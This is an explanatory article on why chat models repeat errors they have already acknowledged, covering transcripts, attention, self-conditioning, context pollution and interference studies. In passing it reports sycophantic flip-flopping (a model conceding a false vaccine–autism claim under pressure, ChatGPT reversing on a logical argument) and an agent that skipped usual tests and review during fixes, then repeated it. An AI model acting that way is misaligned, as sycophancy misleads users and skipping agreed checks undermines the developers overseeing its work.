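# Why language models repeat errors they have already acknowledged within one conversation

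## What the failure is and how a model carries a conversation

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and some of their users have described a failure. The chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user shows it evidence, the chatbot writes that it was mistaken (the *acknowledgement*), and later in the same conversation it gives the wrong answer again (the *repeated error*).

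Suppose a user asks when a certain bridge opened, and the model answers 1932. The user pastes in a line from the county's register of bridges, which gives 1935. The model acknowledges that its first answer was wrong and that the bridge opened in 1935. After a few questions about tolls and traffic, the user asks how old the bridge was in 1950, and the model answers 18. The right answer is 15. Since 18 is 1950 minus 1932, the model has gone back to the old date, though its reply doesn't mention it.

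The user's last question is a *probe*, which asks about a corrected point again, in the same words or from another angle, to test whether the correction still holds. An answer to a probe counts as a repeated error if it depends on the claim the model has withdrawn, so 18 counts just as 1932 would.

The novelist John Scalzi described a very similar failure in a post of 27 August 2024, which appears in Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*. By his account, a chatbot denied that "strawberry" contains three r's, agreed after he worked to persuade it, and then gave the wrong number again when he repeated the question in the same thread. This is one person's report about models that are now two years old, and he gives no count of attempts, so it doesn't show how often current models fail this way.

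Stefano Natangelo, a physician in the oncology department of the University of Milan, gave a more formal description in October 2025. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) proposes five requirements for judging whether an AI system remains the same conversational partner over time: memory for the facts that matter, goals that hold under pressure, self-correction, a stable voice and stable positions, and a stable role. Under self-correction, Natangelo described a model that accepts a user's correction and later "reintroduces an equally problematic option", and he listed repeating a corrected mistake among the failures the test should catch. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements of models, and it is mostly concerned with gaps of days or weeks between sessions. The bridge example is narrower and in one way stranger, because the correction is still in the conversation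 when the model repeats the mistake.

### Four failures that resemble it

A model might read the register entry and keep answering 1932. It would then also get the bridge's age wrong, but it would not have acknowledged an error, and its answer of 18 would agree with what it had written before. Scalzi's chatbot started out this way. In such a case the evidence never changes the answer, whereas in the bridge example it changed the answer for one reply.

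Sycophancy is agreeing with the user because the user insists, without good evidence. In the bridge example, the user had a document, so the model had a good reason to change its answer. It would have been sycophantic if it had correctly answered 1935 and then given in to a user who insisted on 1932 without evidence. In Natangelo's example, a model writes that the evidence shows vaccines do not cause autism, the user asserts three turns later that they do, and the model replies that the user may be right and that there are debates. *Generative AI Confidently Wrong* (2026) documents a similar, real exchange from July 2026. Asked repeatedly whether an elementary logical argument was sound, a paid version of ChatGPT went from a qualified yes to no and back to yes, although the user had supplied no new relevant information. Sycophancy and repeating an acknowledged error can still occur together,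 since a model may acknowledge an error only because the user pressed it and then repeat it.

A correction can also drop out of the *context*, which is all the text the model receives when it writes a reply, including instructions, earlier turns and documents. The context window is the maximum size of the context, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's newer models have a window of a million tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes two ways to handle a conversation that outgrows the window. A chat interface can discard the oldest text first, or the server can replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary (Anthropic calls this compaction). Once the register entry and the acknowledgement are gone, the model can no longer apply the correction.

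Discarding the oldest text removes the original wrong answer before the correction, so for a while the model would have only the correction to read. A careless summary could instead keep the wrong answer, 1932, and leave out the exchange that corrected it. The bridge conversation would be only a few hundred tokens long, so neither method would apply.

Finally, the model might make a new mistake. If it started from 1935 but subtracted wrongly and answered 25, it would have kept the correction and made an arithmetic error. Natangelo gives a medical case that is harder to classify. A user has favism, an inherited enzyme deficiency in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. The model suggests aspirin for pain, the user objects that favism rules it out, and the model then suggests nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that carries the same kind of warning. Natangelo treats this as a failure to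 take in a correction, which is fair because the model overlooked the same fact twice. But the second piece of bad advice is new, and the model in his example never acknowledges the first. The distinction matters for testing because a tester can find a repeated error by looking for the old answer, but needs to know some pharmacology to find the nitrofurantoin mistake.

### What happens at each turn

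Behind the chat window, a conversation is a list of messages. Each message has content and a *role label*, which marks where the content came from. The documentation of Opper, which sells access to models, lists four labels: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for what the person typed, "assistant" for what the model wrote, and "tool" for the results of programs the model called. The earlier user and assistant messages make up the *transcript*.

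When the user first asks about the bridge, the application sends the model a system message and the question. Software splits this text into tokens, and the model processes them using its *weights*, the very large set of numbers that training has fixed. Whatever the model learned in training, its *stored knowledge*, sits in those numbers. For each possible next token the model computes a probability, which one can write as

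p(next token | context, θ)

where θ stands for the weights. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text, and so on until the reply is complete. Nothing in the context mentions an opening date at this stage. The year 1932 therefore comes out of the weights, either because the training text contained it or because it was a plausible guess.

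When the user sends a second message, the whole procedure starts again. This time the application sends the first question, the model's first answer under the label "assistant", and the new message with the register entry. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each request for text as "independent and stateless" and instructs developers to continue a conversation by adding the model's previous output to the next request. The model generates its acknowledgement from the conversation so far, token by token, just as it generated the first answer. An acknowledgement is a likely continuation when a register entry contradicts an earlier claim in the text.

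The context changes between the first turn and the second, but θ stays the same. Natangelo points out that users cannot alter a model's weights during a conversation, and that what looks like learning is usually text added to the prompt. If the user started a new conversation and asked when the bridge opened, the model would be as likely to answer 1932 as it was before the correction.

Some services handle the resending for the developer. OpenAI, for example, can keep the conversation on its servers so that the developer sends only the newest message. The company describes this newer interface as stateful, but the state is a stored list of messages. The model's input still includes the earlier text at every turn, so OpenAI bills the developer for all the earlier input tokens again.

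By the time the user asks about 1950, the context contains both years. The first answer, 1932, is still there, labelled as the assistant's, because the acknowledgement only added text below it. The year 1935 appears in the register entry and in the acknowledgement. If the model had phrased its acknowledgement as "1935, not 1932", it would have repeated the wrong year. The earlier error can therefore influence later replies, which is one form of what researchers call context pollution. The weights that first produced 1932 may also still favour it over 1935. The user's question contains neither date, so the model has to arrive at an opening year and subtract it from 1950. Here it produced "18", the result of subtracting 1932.

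Natangelo attributes such failures to the stateless design, because a model with no lasting state has no way to turn a correction into a standing constraint. This convincingly explains why the correction has no special force, but it cannot fully explain the bridge example, since a stateless model will still answer 15 if it uses the right line of the transcript. The correction was still in the context when the user asked about 1950, so something else must explain why the model didn't use it.

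### Attention and cached computation

*Attention* is the part of the computation that determines how much each piece of the context contributes to the next token. The model compares the current position with every earlier token, gives each of those tokens a share of influence, and combines their information in proportion to those shares. The shares add up to one, so a larger share for one token leaves less for the rest. A modern model makes many such comparisons in parallel in each of its many layers, and it computes new shares for every token it writes.

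In the bridge example, both years are in the transcript when the model begins its answer about 1950, and the outcome depends partly on how strongly each year influences that answer. Natangelo writes that attention typically favours recent text and text that resembles the current question, and that models have no lasting register for marking facts they must keep. He draws this from other researchers' work and ran no tests himself, but the lack of a register follows from the models' design. The only sign in the transcript that the first answer was withdrawn is the wording of the acknowledgement, which helps only to the extent that training has shaped the model to discount a claim that is later retracted.

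Every turn sends the earlier text again, but providers avoid much of the repeated work by caching, which means keeping the intermediate results that the model computed from that text and reusing them at the next turn. The model could compute these results again from the same words, so the cache adds no memory beyond the transcript. Anthropic explains that caching changes what a customer pays for the earlier tokens, but that those tokens still take up room in the context window. If the provider clears the cache overnight and the user returns in the morning, the model processes the whole transcript again, including 1932 and 1935, and has the same information about the bridge as before.

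### Reasoning text and product memory

Many current systems are *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer. In its reasoning at the second turn of the bridge conversation, such a model might compare its answer with the register, conclude that the register is the better source, and note that any later calculation should start from 1935. The user may see only the short reply that follows. Whether the model can read its earlier reasoning at the next turn depends on the provider and the version.

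OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in a copy from June 2026, describes a conversation in which the user's input and the model's output carry over from turn to turn but the reasoning does not. For OpenAI's openly downloadable models, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer, and to keep it only while the model is still calling tools. More recently, OpenAI added a setting that brings the available reasoning from all earlier turns back into the context. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, lists that setting as available only for GPT-5.6 and newer. Anthropic's models keep earlier reasoning in the context by default starting with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Anthropic's software removes it for older Opus and Sonnet models.

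A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, suggests what losing earlier reasoning can do. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change that Anthropic made on 26 March 2026. Engineers meant the software to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the bug made it keep clearing reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning during most of the same period and published no count of repeated mistakes. Keeping the reasoning also would not always help in a case like the bridge, since any reasoning that first led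 to 1932 would stay in the context too.

Several products advertise a "memory" that lasts from one conversation to the next. According to Natangelo, this memory is mostly storage outside the model, from which software puts saved notes back into the prompt later. If such a feature saved the sentence "the bridge opened in 1935", the sentence would enter a new conversation as one more line of context. The model's weights would not change, and the line would help only if the software retrieved it at the right moment and the model then followed it.

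The first of those conditions can fail as easily as the last. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, described building an app with Claude, which could write lessons to files and read them back at the start of each conversation. Claude made a series of emergency fixes without the usual tests and review, and saved no note about it. Four days later it took the same shortcuts, apologised, and this time wrote the rule down. By then, a separate file of project rules had grown past 500 lines. Meiklejohn reported that the memory system had prevented zero mistakes, but that figure needs some caution, because when a note works, there is no incident for a developer to notice.

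## How a wrong answer left in the conversation affects later answers

Correcting a mistake in a chat adds text without deleting the original error, so the wrong date in the bridge example stays in the context unless the user restarts the conversation from an earlier point.

If old replies like this one lead to new errors, a model should do better when someone deletes its side of the conversation. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft Research wrote this claim as an inequality in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026):

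p(correct | Uₜ, Aₜ₋₁) < p(correct | Uₜ)

Uₜ stands for all the user's messages up to the current turn t, and Aₜ₋₁ for all the assistant's earlier replies. The left side is the chance of a correct reply when the model receives both, and the right side is the chance when it receives only the user's messages. The researchers' claim is about the average, so the old replies may still help in a given conversation.

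Deleting the model's earlier replies should help somewhat in the bridge conversation. It would remove 1932 from the context but keep 1935, which came from the register entry the user supplied. It would also remove the acknowledgement, but the model would no longer need it. The weights might still favour 1932, though nothing in the context would support it.

Deleting the assistant's earlier replies can raise or lower accuracy, depending on where the necessary information is. In one experiment, a simulated user asked for a database query and gave the requirements a few at a time. GPT-5.4-mini got 56.1% of 107 such conversations right with the full transcript and 69.2% with the assistant's replies deleted. In another experiment, three models handled simulated calls to a phone company's help desk, using tools to diagnose each fault. They succeeded on between 68% and 79% of the calls with full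 transcripts, but on none with the assistant's messages deleted. The diagnostic results were in those messages, so without them the models kept repeating the same lookups until they ran out of steps.

The inequality also applies equally to the assistant's right and wrong replies. To measure the effect of the wrong ones, an experimenter has to vary how many replies are wrong and keep everything else the same.

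### A running sum with planted errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with a task that needs no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs each of 100 common five-letter words with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user sends one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the user sends "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and then "doubt" (−64), the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

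A turn counts as correct if the model made the right change to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The score therefore counts new mistakes but not old ones carried forward in the sum. For example, if the model wrongly replies 60 after "coach" and then −4 after "doubt", which subtracts 64, only the 60 counts as an error, because 60 minus 64 is −4.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That alone doesn't show that earlier errors cause later ones, because a constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would be enough to produce it (0.955¹⁵ ≈ 0.5). But accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which a constant error rate cannot explain.

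The fall in accuracy might come from the longer context or from the greater number of mistakes in it. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, set the share of totals that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The transcripts all had the same number of turns, so length could not explain differences in accuracy between them.

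With a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. As the share of wrong totals in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Sinha and colleagues use the term *self-conditioning* for this increase in a model's error rate when the context contains its own earlier errors.

Long conversations reduced accuracy less in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the history filled with wrong totals. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this weakness is related to the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Models can do this because they are good at predicting what would come next in a given text. Larger models are better at predicting what would come next, including in a text full of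 mistakes.

When the researchers switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, wrong earlier totals no longer lowered accuracy at turn 100, even if every one of them was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer, may weaken its tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Another possible reason they give is that the software removed old reasoning from the transcript, so the model worked on each turn more independently. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier totals, so they presumably added up the numbers again from the user's words, which were all still in the context. In the bridge conversation, the equivalent would be to take the date from the register entry each time.

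Google's Gemma3 models, which are not reasoning models, still self-conditioned when Sinha and colleagues instructed them to think step by step and planted errors in both their written-out working and their totals. This isn't a clean comparison with the Qwen3 reasoning models, because the Gemma3 models' old working had to stay in the transcript. When the researchers removed it, the models stopped showing their working. The difference in results could therefore come from the reasoning models' training or from their cleaner transcripts.

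Two further experiments tested simple fixes. One prompted the models to check their previous total at every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. The Gemma3 models became more accurate in the early turns, but the checks added so much text that the models filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and often made mistakes in the check itself.

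In the other experiment, Gemma3 12B received only the most recent turns, and the fewer it received, the longer it stayed accurate. Part of that gain may come from the shorter context alone, since the cut removed text as well as errors. The gain also depends on a feature of the task that most conversations lack, which is that the latest total contains everything the model needs to know about the past.

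A more important difference from the bridge example is that no one corrects the planted totals and the model never admits they are wrong. Many of the planted histories also contain dozens of errors, while the bridge conversation contains one. The experiment is strong evidence that uncorrected errors cause more errors, at least in models that answer without reasoning. It doesn't show how much of the effect remains after the model acknowledges an error.

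Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning outside their own task, in records of failed attempts by AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps). They read other researchers' notes on each failure and picked out cases where an agent kept repeating a mistake. From these, they estimated that something similar to self-conditioning was involved in 20% of the failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. They had no corrected histories for comparison, so an agent may have repeated a mistake simply because the step was too hard for it.

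### Carry-over in real conversations

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each five to ten exchanges long. Four models wrote new replies to the users' messages, and the researchers varied how much of the earlier conversation the models received:

- the full transcript
- the user's messages, with a placeholder for each of the assistant's replies
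- the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply
- only the most recent exchange before the current message
- only the current message

Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each reply was better or worse than the one written with the full transcript. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with GPT-5 about quality in 74 of them.

Summaries often worked at least as well as the full transcript, and for most of the models the latest exchange was also enough. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality somewhat, and keeping only the current message lowered it a lot. So the inequality looks doubtful for real conversations as a whole, where people ask a chatbot to shorten a draft or fix code from one of its earlier replies. But deleting the replies made little difference for the 36.4% of users' later messages that could stand on their own.

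The researchers took the earlier replies from the original logs, so most of the "own words" in this comparison came from other models. They also ran a version using replies each model had written itself. In that version, two of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did better when the replies were left out.

The clearest support for the inequality comes from mathematics, where the answers are known and no judge is needed. Huang and colleagues used 103 school-level word problems from GSM8K in a format introduced by Philippe Laban and colleagues, in which the user reveals each problem a piece at a time. Models do worse in this format than when they get the same problems in a single message. When the researchers removed the assistant's earlier replies, accuracy recovered only partly, so those replies cannot be the whole cause. In some of the failures that this fixed,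 the model had made up a detail early on and carried it through several turns. In another, faulty reasoning from an earlier turn had led the model to conclude that the problem was impossible.

Huang and colleagues use the term *context pollution* for errors, assumptions and style that pass from the assistant's earlier replies into later ones. To estimate how common it is, they had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, examine 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote in 150 of the conversations. Haiku flagged context pollution in 104 of the replies (14.3%), across 59 of the conversations (39.3%).

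| What carried over | What went wrong in the later reply | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Task or assumptions | It followed an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction | 39 |
| Code | It reused incorrect code, or syntax from the wrong programming language | 30 |
| False facts | It repeated a false claim or treated it as true | 27 |
| Reasoning style | It repeated or amplified long-winded reasoning or habits of style | 6 |
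| Formulas | It reused an earlier formula incorrectly | 1 |

These counts add up to 103, one fewer than the total that Huang and colleagues give.

The false facts most closely match the bridge example. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators, although adults narrate both. The user then asked for an abstract of a text that mentioned neither book, and the model named both again. When it wrote the abstract without seeing its earlier replies, it left them out. But the user had never pointed out the mistake, so nothing in the conversation had identified it as wrong.

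The 14.3% is a share of all replies, including those in conversations with no earlier error to repeat, so it should not be read as a *repeat rate*, the share of admitted errors that a model makes again. Even the narrower figure for false facts, 27 of 729 or 3.7%, mixes corrected and uncorrected errors. The figures also depend on how accurately Haiku flagged replies. The researchers reviewed some of the flagged replies by hand, which can expose false alarms but not cases that Haiku missed.

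The results limit what we can conclude from reasoning models' success on the running sum. GPT-5.2 was using medium reasoning in these conversations, and Qwen3-4B had reasoning switched on when it repeated the claim about the two novels. A model can work out a running sum without looking at its earlier replies, but it often can't revise a draft without them. A real conversation therefore gives it more reason to use old text and more opportunity to copy a mistake.

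### Is it the content or the length?

Huang and colleagues also tested whether long transcripts cause these problems regardless of their content. For the 96 flagged replies in the three largest categories, they replaced every earlier assistant message with an equal length of random Wikipedia text or, in the coding cases, random Python code. GPT-5.2 then wrote each reply again, and Haiku flagged none of the new versions.

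This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test could hardly have come out any other way. Haiku's instructions were to look for harmful content from the assistant's earlier replies. A random encyclopedia passage contains no claim about who narrates *The Bell Jar*, so a new reply has no such claim to repeat. If the length of the transcript had caused a new mistake, the instructions would have given Haiku no reason to count it as pollution.

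Another problem is that Huang and colleagues regenerated only replies that Haiku had already flagged. Because a model's output varies between attempts, some of these would probably not have been flagged on a second attempt with the original transcript. The researchers did not report such an attempt, so it is unclear how many of the 96 cases disappeared because of the filler. They also did not try filler on the 625 replies that Haiku had not flagged, where it might have introduced errors.

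A better control keeps the earlier text relevant and changes only whether it is right, as Sinha and colleagues did with their planted totals. Another good option is to remove one passage at a time. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* took 111 passages from the assistant's replies in 30 conversations and reran the final turn many times with and without each passage, changing nothing else. It scored the results by measured accuracy, without using a model as judge.

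On average, removing a passage raised accuracy by two percentage points. But for 16 of the passages, removal changed accuracy by at least 25 points, up or down, when chance alone would have produced about nine such changes. The researchers also planted a false statement, and removing it raised accuracy by about 37 points. A planted statement may stand out more than a natural mistake, so that figure could overstate the usual harm. Most of what a model has written seems to have little effect on its later answers, but a few passages seem to have a large one. A wrong date that later answers depend on could easily be one of those few.

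### Copying the error or imitating an unreliable speaker

A wrong answer may affect later ones because models copy from their context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a mechanism for this. A model's attention makes many comparisons in parallel, each called a head. Some of these, called *induction heads*, follow a rule: if A was followed by B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, predict B. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and "The cat" appears again, the model becomes more likely to predict "sat on the mat". The rule works even for sequences that never appeared in training.

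*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested whether the heads cause this behaviour by giving small models artificial sequences to learn from context and then disabling all the induction heads. Two of the models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, dropped to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

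*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the more often a sentence had appeared in the context, the more likely a model was to write it again. The effect was stronger for sentences that the model had already found likely. If the same is true of facts in a conversation, errors such as the date 1932 should be especially persistent, because the model generated that date from its weights before it appeared anywhere in the text. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments concerned whole sentences repeated word for word and predate ChatGPT.

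The other explanation is that the model imitates the kind of speaker it finds in the transcript. Its training text contains reliable and unreliable people, and someone who has just given several wrong answers will probably give another. Suppose that one speaker in 10,000 is wrong 90% of the time and everyone else is wrong 5% of the time. Each wrong answer then multiplies the odds that the speaker is unreliable by 18 (90 ÷ 5). The probability that the speaker is unreliable is about 3% after two wrong answers, 37% after three, and 91% after four. A model that predicted text on this basis would change little after one or two errors, but would make many more after three or four.

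An independent experimenter tested this idea on GPT-3.5 in 2023. The model answered easy questions with two options, such as whether apples are red or blue. Each question followed a transcript in which the assistant had answered up to ten others wrongly. With most of the instructions tried, one or two wrong answers made almost no difference. After that, each additional wrong answer raised the error rate by about seven percentage points, to roughly 70% after ten. This rise is much more gradual than in the invented example. When instructed to match the accuracy of its previous answers, the model had an error rate above 90% after only four wrong answers.

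A wrong answer might start an *incorrectness cascade*, in which each new error enters the context and makes further errors more likely, until the model is stuck giving wrong answers. The experiment did not test for this, because every trial began with a prepared history and ended after one reply.

The first published version of these results showed almost no effect. The experimenter then found a bug in the code, which had given the earlier wrong answers the role label "system" instead of "assistant". With the right label, the error rate rose. The bug had accidentally created a comparison, which showed that the same kind of wrong answers raised the error rate much more when they seemed to come from the assistant than when they seemed to come from a different speaker. That fits imitation well. Each question was different, so copying a particular answer couldn't explain the rise. However, the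 model may have learned the rule "choose the false option" from the examples, without forming a picture of an unreliable speaker. The results also come from GPT-3.5, which is a very old model by now.

The filler test offers weak evidence that newer models also treat text labeled as the assistant's as their own. In one case, GPT-5.2 added an apology to its reply and called its earlier messages "unrelated garbage text".

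An experiment by the San Diego and Microsoft researchers suggests that a wrong claim can also mislead a model that is only reading the transcript, not continuing it as the same speaker. They used a separate model to review conversations and list what the user had asked for, then passed its analysis to the model that was answering. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 60% to 80% when the reviewer saw only the user's messages. When the reviewer also saw the assistant's replies, accuracy fell to 40%. These results come from single runs, so the exact figures may not hold up.

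The two explanations predict different mistakes. If the model copies, it should return to 1932 or to something it calculates from 1932, such as an age of 18. If it imitates an unreliable speaker, it should make more mistakes of every kind, including mistakes about the tolls or the engineer's name. An experimenter could compare two versions of the bridge conversation, one with the error and its correction and one in which the assistant gave 1935 from the start. Each version would be followed by a question about the bridge's age and an unrelated question. Copying should affect only the answer about age, while imitation should affect both answers.

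Existing evidence supports each explanation for a different kind of error. The running-sum results show a general rise in errors, since old mistakes that merely carry forward are not counted. In the example of the novels with supposed child narrators, the same claim came back. Copying seems the more likely cause when the model has acknowledged the error, because a single mistake had almost no effect on GPT-3.5's accuracy on other questions, and a speaker who admits a mistake and gives the right date seems likely to keep using the right date.

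Copying alone doesn't fully explain the error, because the model could just as well copy 1935, the more recent date. If it uses 1932 anyway, the older information must be interfering with the newer. Psychologists call this proactive interference when it happens in human memory.

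## How corrections get lost or confused with older information

In a typical experiment on proactive interference, people learn to pair a cue with one word and later pair the same cue with another. The earlier word then makes the later one harder to recall. The bridge conversation has a similar structure, with 1932 given first as the opening year and 1935 given later. A correction can also fail because it lies far back in a long conversation, because irrelevant text surrounds it, or because software dropped or distorted it when shortening the transcript.

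### Retrieving an older value

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapted the memory experiment for language models. The prompts contain a stream of pairs, each with a key, such as "landform", and a value, such as "dune". The same keys recur with new values, and at the end the model must report the latest value of each key.

Suppose that one key is the toll on the bridge and that it receives four values, scattered among updates to other keys:

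toll: 10 cents … toll: 15 cents … toll: 20 cents … toll: 25 cents

The right answer is 25 cents, but the model could confuse it with the three outdated values. In the main experiment, each of 46 keys received between 3 and 400 values. The prompt contains 138 outdated values when each key has four values, and 18,354 when each has 400.

Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of values per key, so going from 4 values to 8 lowered it by about as many percentage points as going from 200 to 400. Medium-sized models began with perfect accuracy but, with one exception, scored 0% at 400 values per key. The largest models still did fairly well at 400.

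When there were few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the last update, such as 20 cents in the toll example. With more updates, they came from further back in the stream. Under the heaviest loads, models increasingly gave values that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

More updates also make the prompt longer, which might have caused the decline. Wang and Sun therefore kept the stream the same length and changed only how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked for two keys but scored below 5% when asked for all 46. Prompt length therefore can't be the whole explanation, though asking for more keys increases the amount of work as well as the interference.

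*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts of equal length with and without repeated updates. GPT-4o and two models with about 70 billion parameters made mistakes when the prompt contained 64 old values, but none when it contained no updates. In 331 of its 333 mistakes on a similar test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave an old value of the right variable.

Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted interference better, while the size of the context window made no measurable difference. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models and saw average accuracy fall from 94% with three values per key to 3% with 300. They found no significant link between model size and resistance to interference, but they had to estimate the sizes of the proprietary models, whereas Wang and Sun analyzed size only in open models.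 Even in that analysis, size and context length together explained only 26% of the variation. Individual models differed widely. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170, GPT-5 scored 99 and o1 scored 22.

The two studies also differ on which old values models return. Chattaraj and Raj found that models tended to return early values even when there were few updates. This difference doesn't matter for the bridge example, which has a single correction and therefore only one old value.

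#### Do instructions to forget help?

Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a key. With 100 updates per key, this improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and the wrong answers clustered around values that came just before the instruction. Telling models to focus on the updates that followed also helped little.

Inserting a fake exchange partway through the stream worked better. The exchange consisted of a question about the current values, an invented reply from the assistant, and a new user message announcing another list. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates per key as it normally did with 30 to 45. The break seems to help by reducing the influence of everything before it, which would be a disadvantage in a conversation where most of the earlier text is still useful.

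#### Why the newer value can lose

Guo and colleagues explain the competition with a simplified model in which the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. Suppose the current value gets three times as much attention as any single old value. With k old values, its share is 3/(3 + k), which is 75% with one old value, 50% with three and 25% with nine. With more than three old values, the language model is more likely to copy one of them than the current value, even though the current value still gets three times as much attention as each old one.

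The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the current value from real models' internal activity, to test whether it was still available when the models gave an old one. When Qwen2.5-7B wrongly gave an old value, the classifier assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%, compared with at most 6.4% in a control with shuffled labels. The model had apparently processed the update but failed to select the new value.

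They also directly strengthened the model's attention to the current value and weakened its attention to the old ones. This corrected between 84% and 95% of the old-value errors in five models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, which is good evidence that attention affects which value a small model selects. However, a separate program had to identify the current value first, so the method isn't a ready-made remedy.

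Newer reasoning models do much better on simple lists. When a single item had 256 old values, GPT-4o gave the current value in only 4 of 36 tests, even when it wrote a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right. Wang and Sun found in 2025 that reasoning rarely helped, but they tested older reasoning models and asked about 46 items at once.

Recent models can still fail when the history is more complicated. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between warehouse slots, and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 questions right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18. Both got all 40 right when the prompt stated the final state. The models could read the state when it was given, but often failed to work it out from a long series of changes.

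#### How much is a list of updates like a correction?

A long list is a much harder test than the bridge conversation, which has only two values for one fact. The bridge transcript also contains an explicit acknowledgement that 1932 was wrong, whereas a new value in the list replaces the old one without comment. But the values in the list are arbitrary words that the user supplied, while the model produced 1932 itself. Its weights may still make that year more likely, an effect the list experiments don't measure.

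Some of Guo and colleagues' dialogues are closer to a single correction: the user changes a preference once, and a later message mentions the old preference but makes clear that it no longer applies. Qwen2.5-7B gave the current preference in 96 of 120 dialogues, and GPT-4o did so in 117. So a small model can fail fairly often after just one change, even when the text marks the old preference as outdated.

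The researchers also had four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, plan bookings after a series of changed and withdrawn requirements. Each model found the best plan in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. Most of the remaining answers were incomplete or unreadable, and none was a readable plan based on outdated requirements. So if a current reasoning model repeats a clearly withdrawn date in a short conversation, simple interference in the transcript is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

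### Distance and surrounding text

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported that models made the least use of information in the middle of a long context. A correction halfway through a long conversation might therefore have less effect than the same correction near the end. Length alone can also reduce accuracy. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) cites research in which models did worse even when the extra text was blank space.

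The position of the wrong answer also matters. Guo and colleagues took a message saying that an old preference no longer applied and moved it closer to the final question, leaving the rest of the dialogue unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the old answer 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. In the bridge conversation, a user who wrote "so it wasn't 1932 after all" just before asking about the bridge's age might make the model more likely to repeat the wrong date.

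This effect doesn't seem to be universal. GPT-4o gave no old answers, regardless of where the message appeared. In a more varied set of dialogues, the increase for Qwen2.5-7B was only about six percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no increase.

Serval examined distance and irrelevant text with a long, easy task. Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write the number of records so far, copy a code and add two integers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of adding. Serval scored these parts separately, so a correct sum still counted when the record count was wrong.

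After the first 200 records, the model missed 4 of 100 duplicates when the original was 5 or 40 records back, 20 of 80 when it was 150 back, and 8 of 80 when it was 300 back. The originals 300 records back were near the start of the conversation, so the results look a little like the pattern in *Lost in the Middle*. But the longer distances could occur only later in the task, so distance, total length and the number of stored codes all changed together.

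The count was accurate in all 20 runs until Serval added a block of irrelevant text before each new record, and then it went wrong in all 20. On one of the two computers used, 5,072 of 8,000 replies contained a wrong count. The same blocks had no clear effect on copying codes or adding integers, although the results don't rule out a moderate one.

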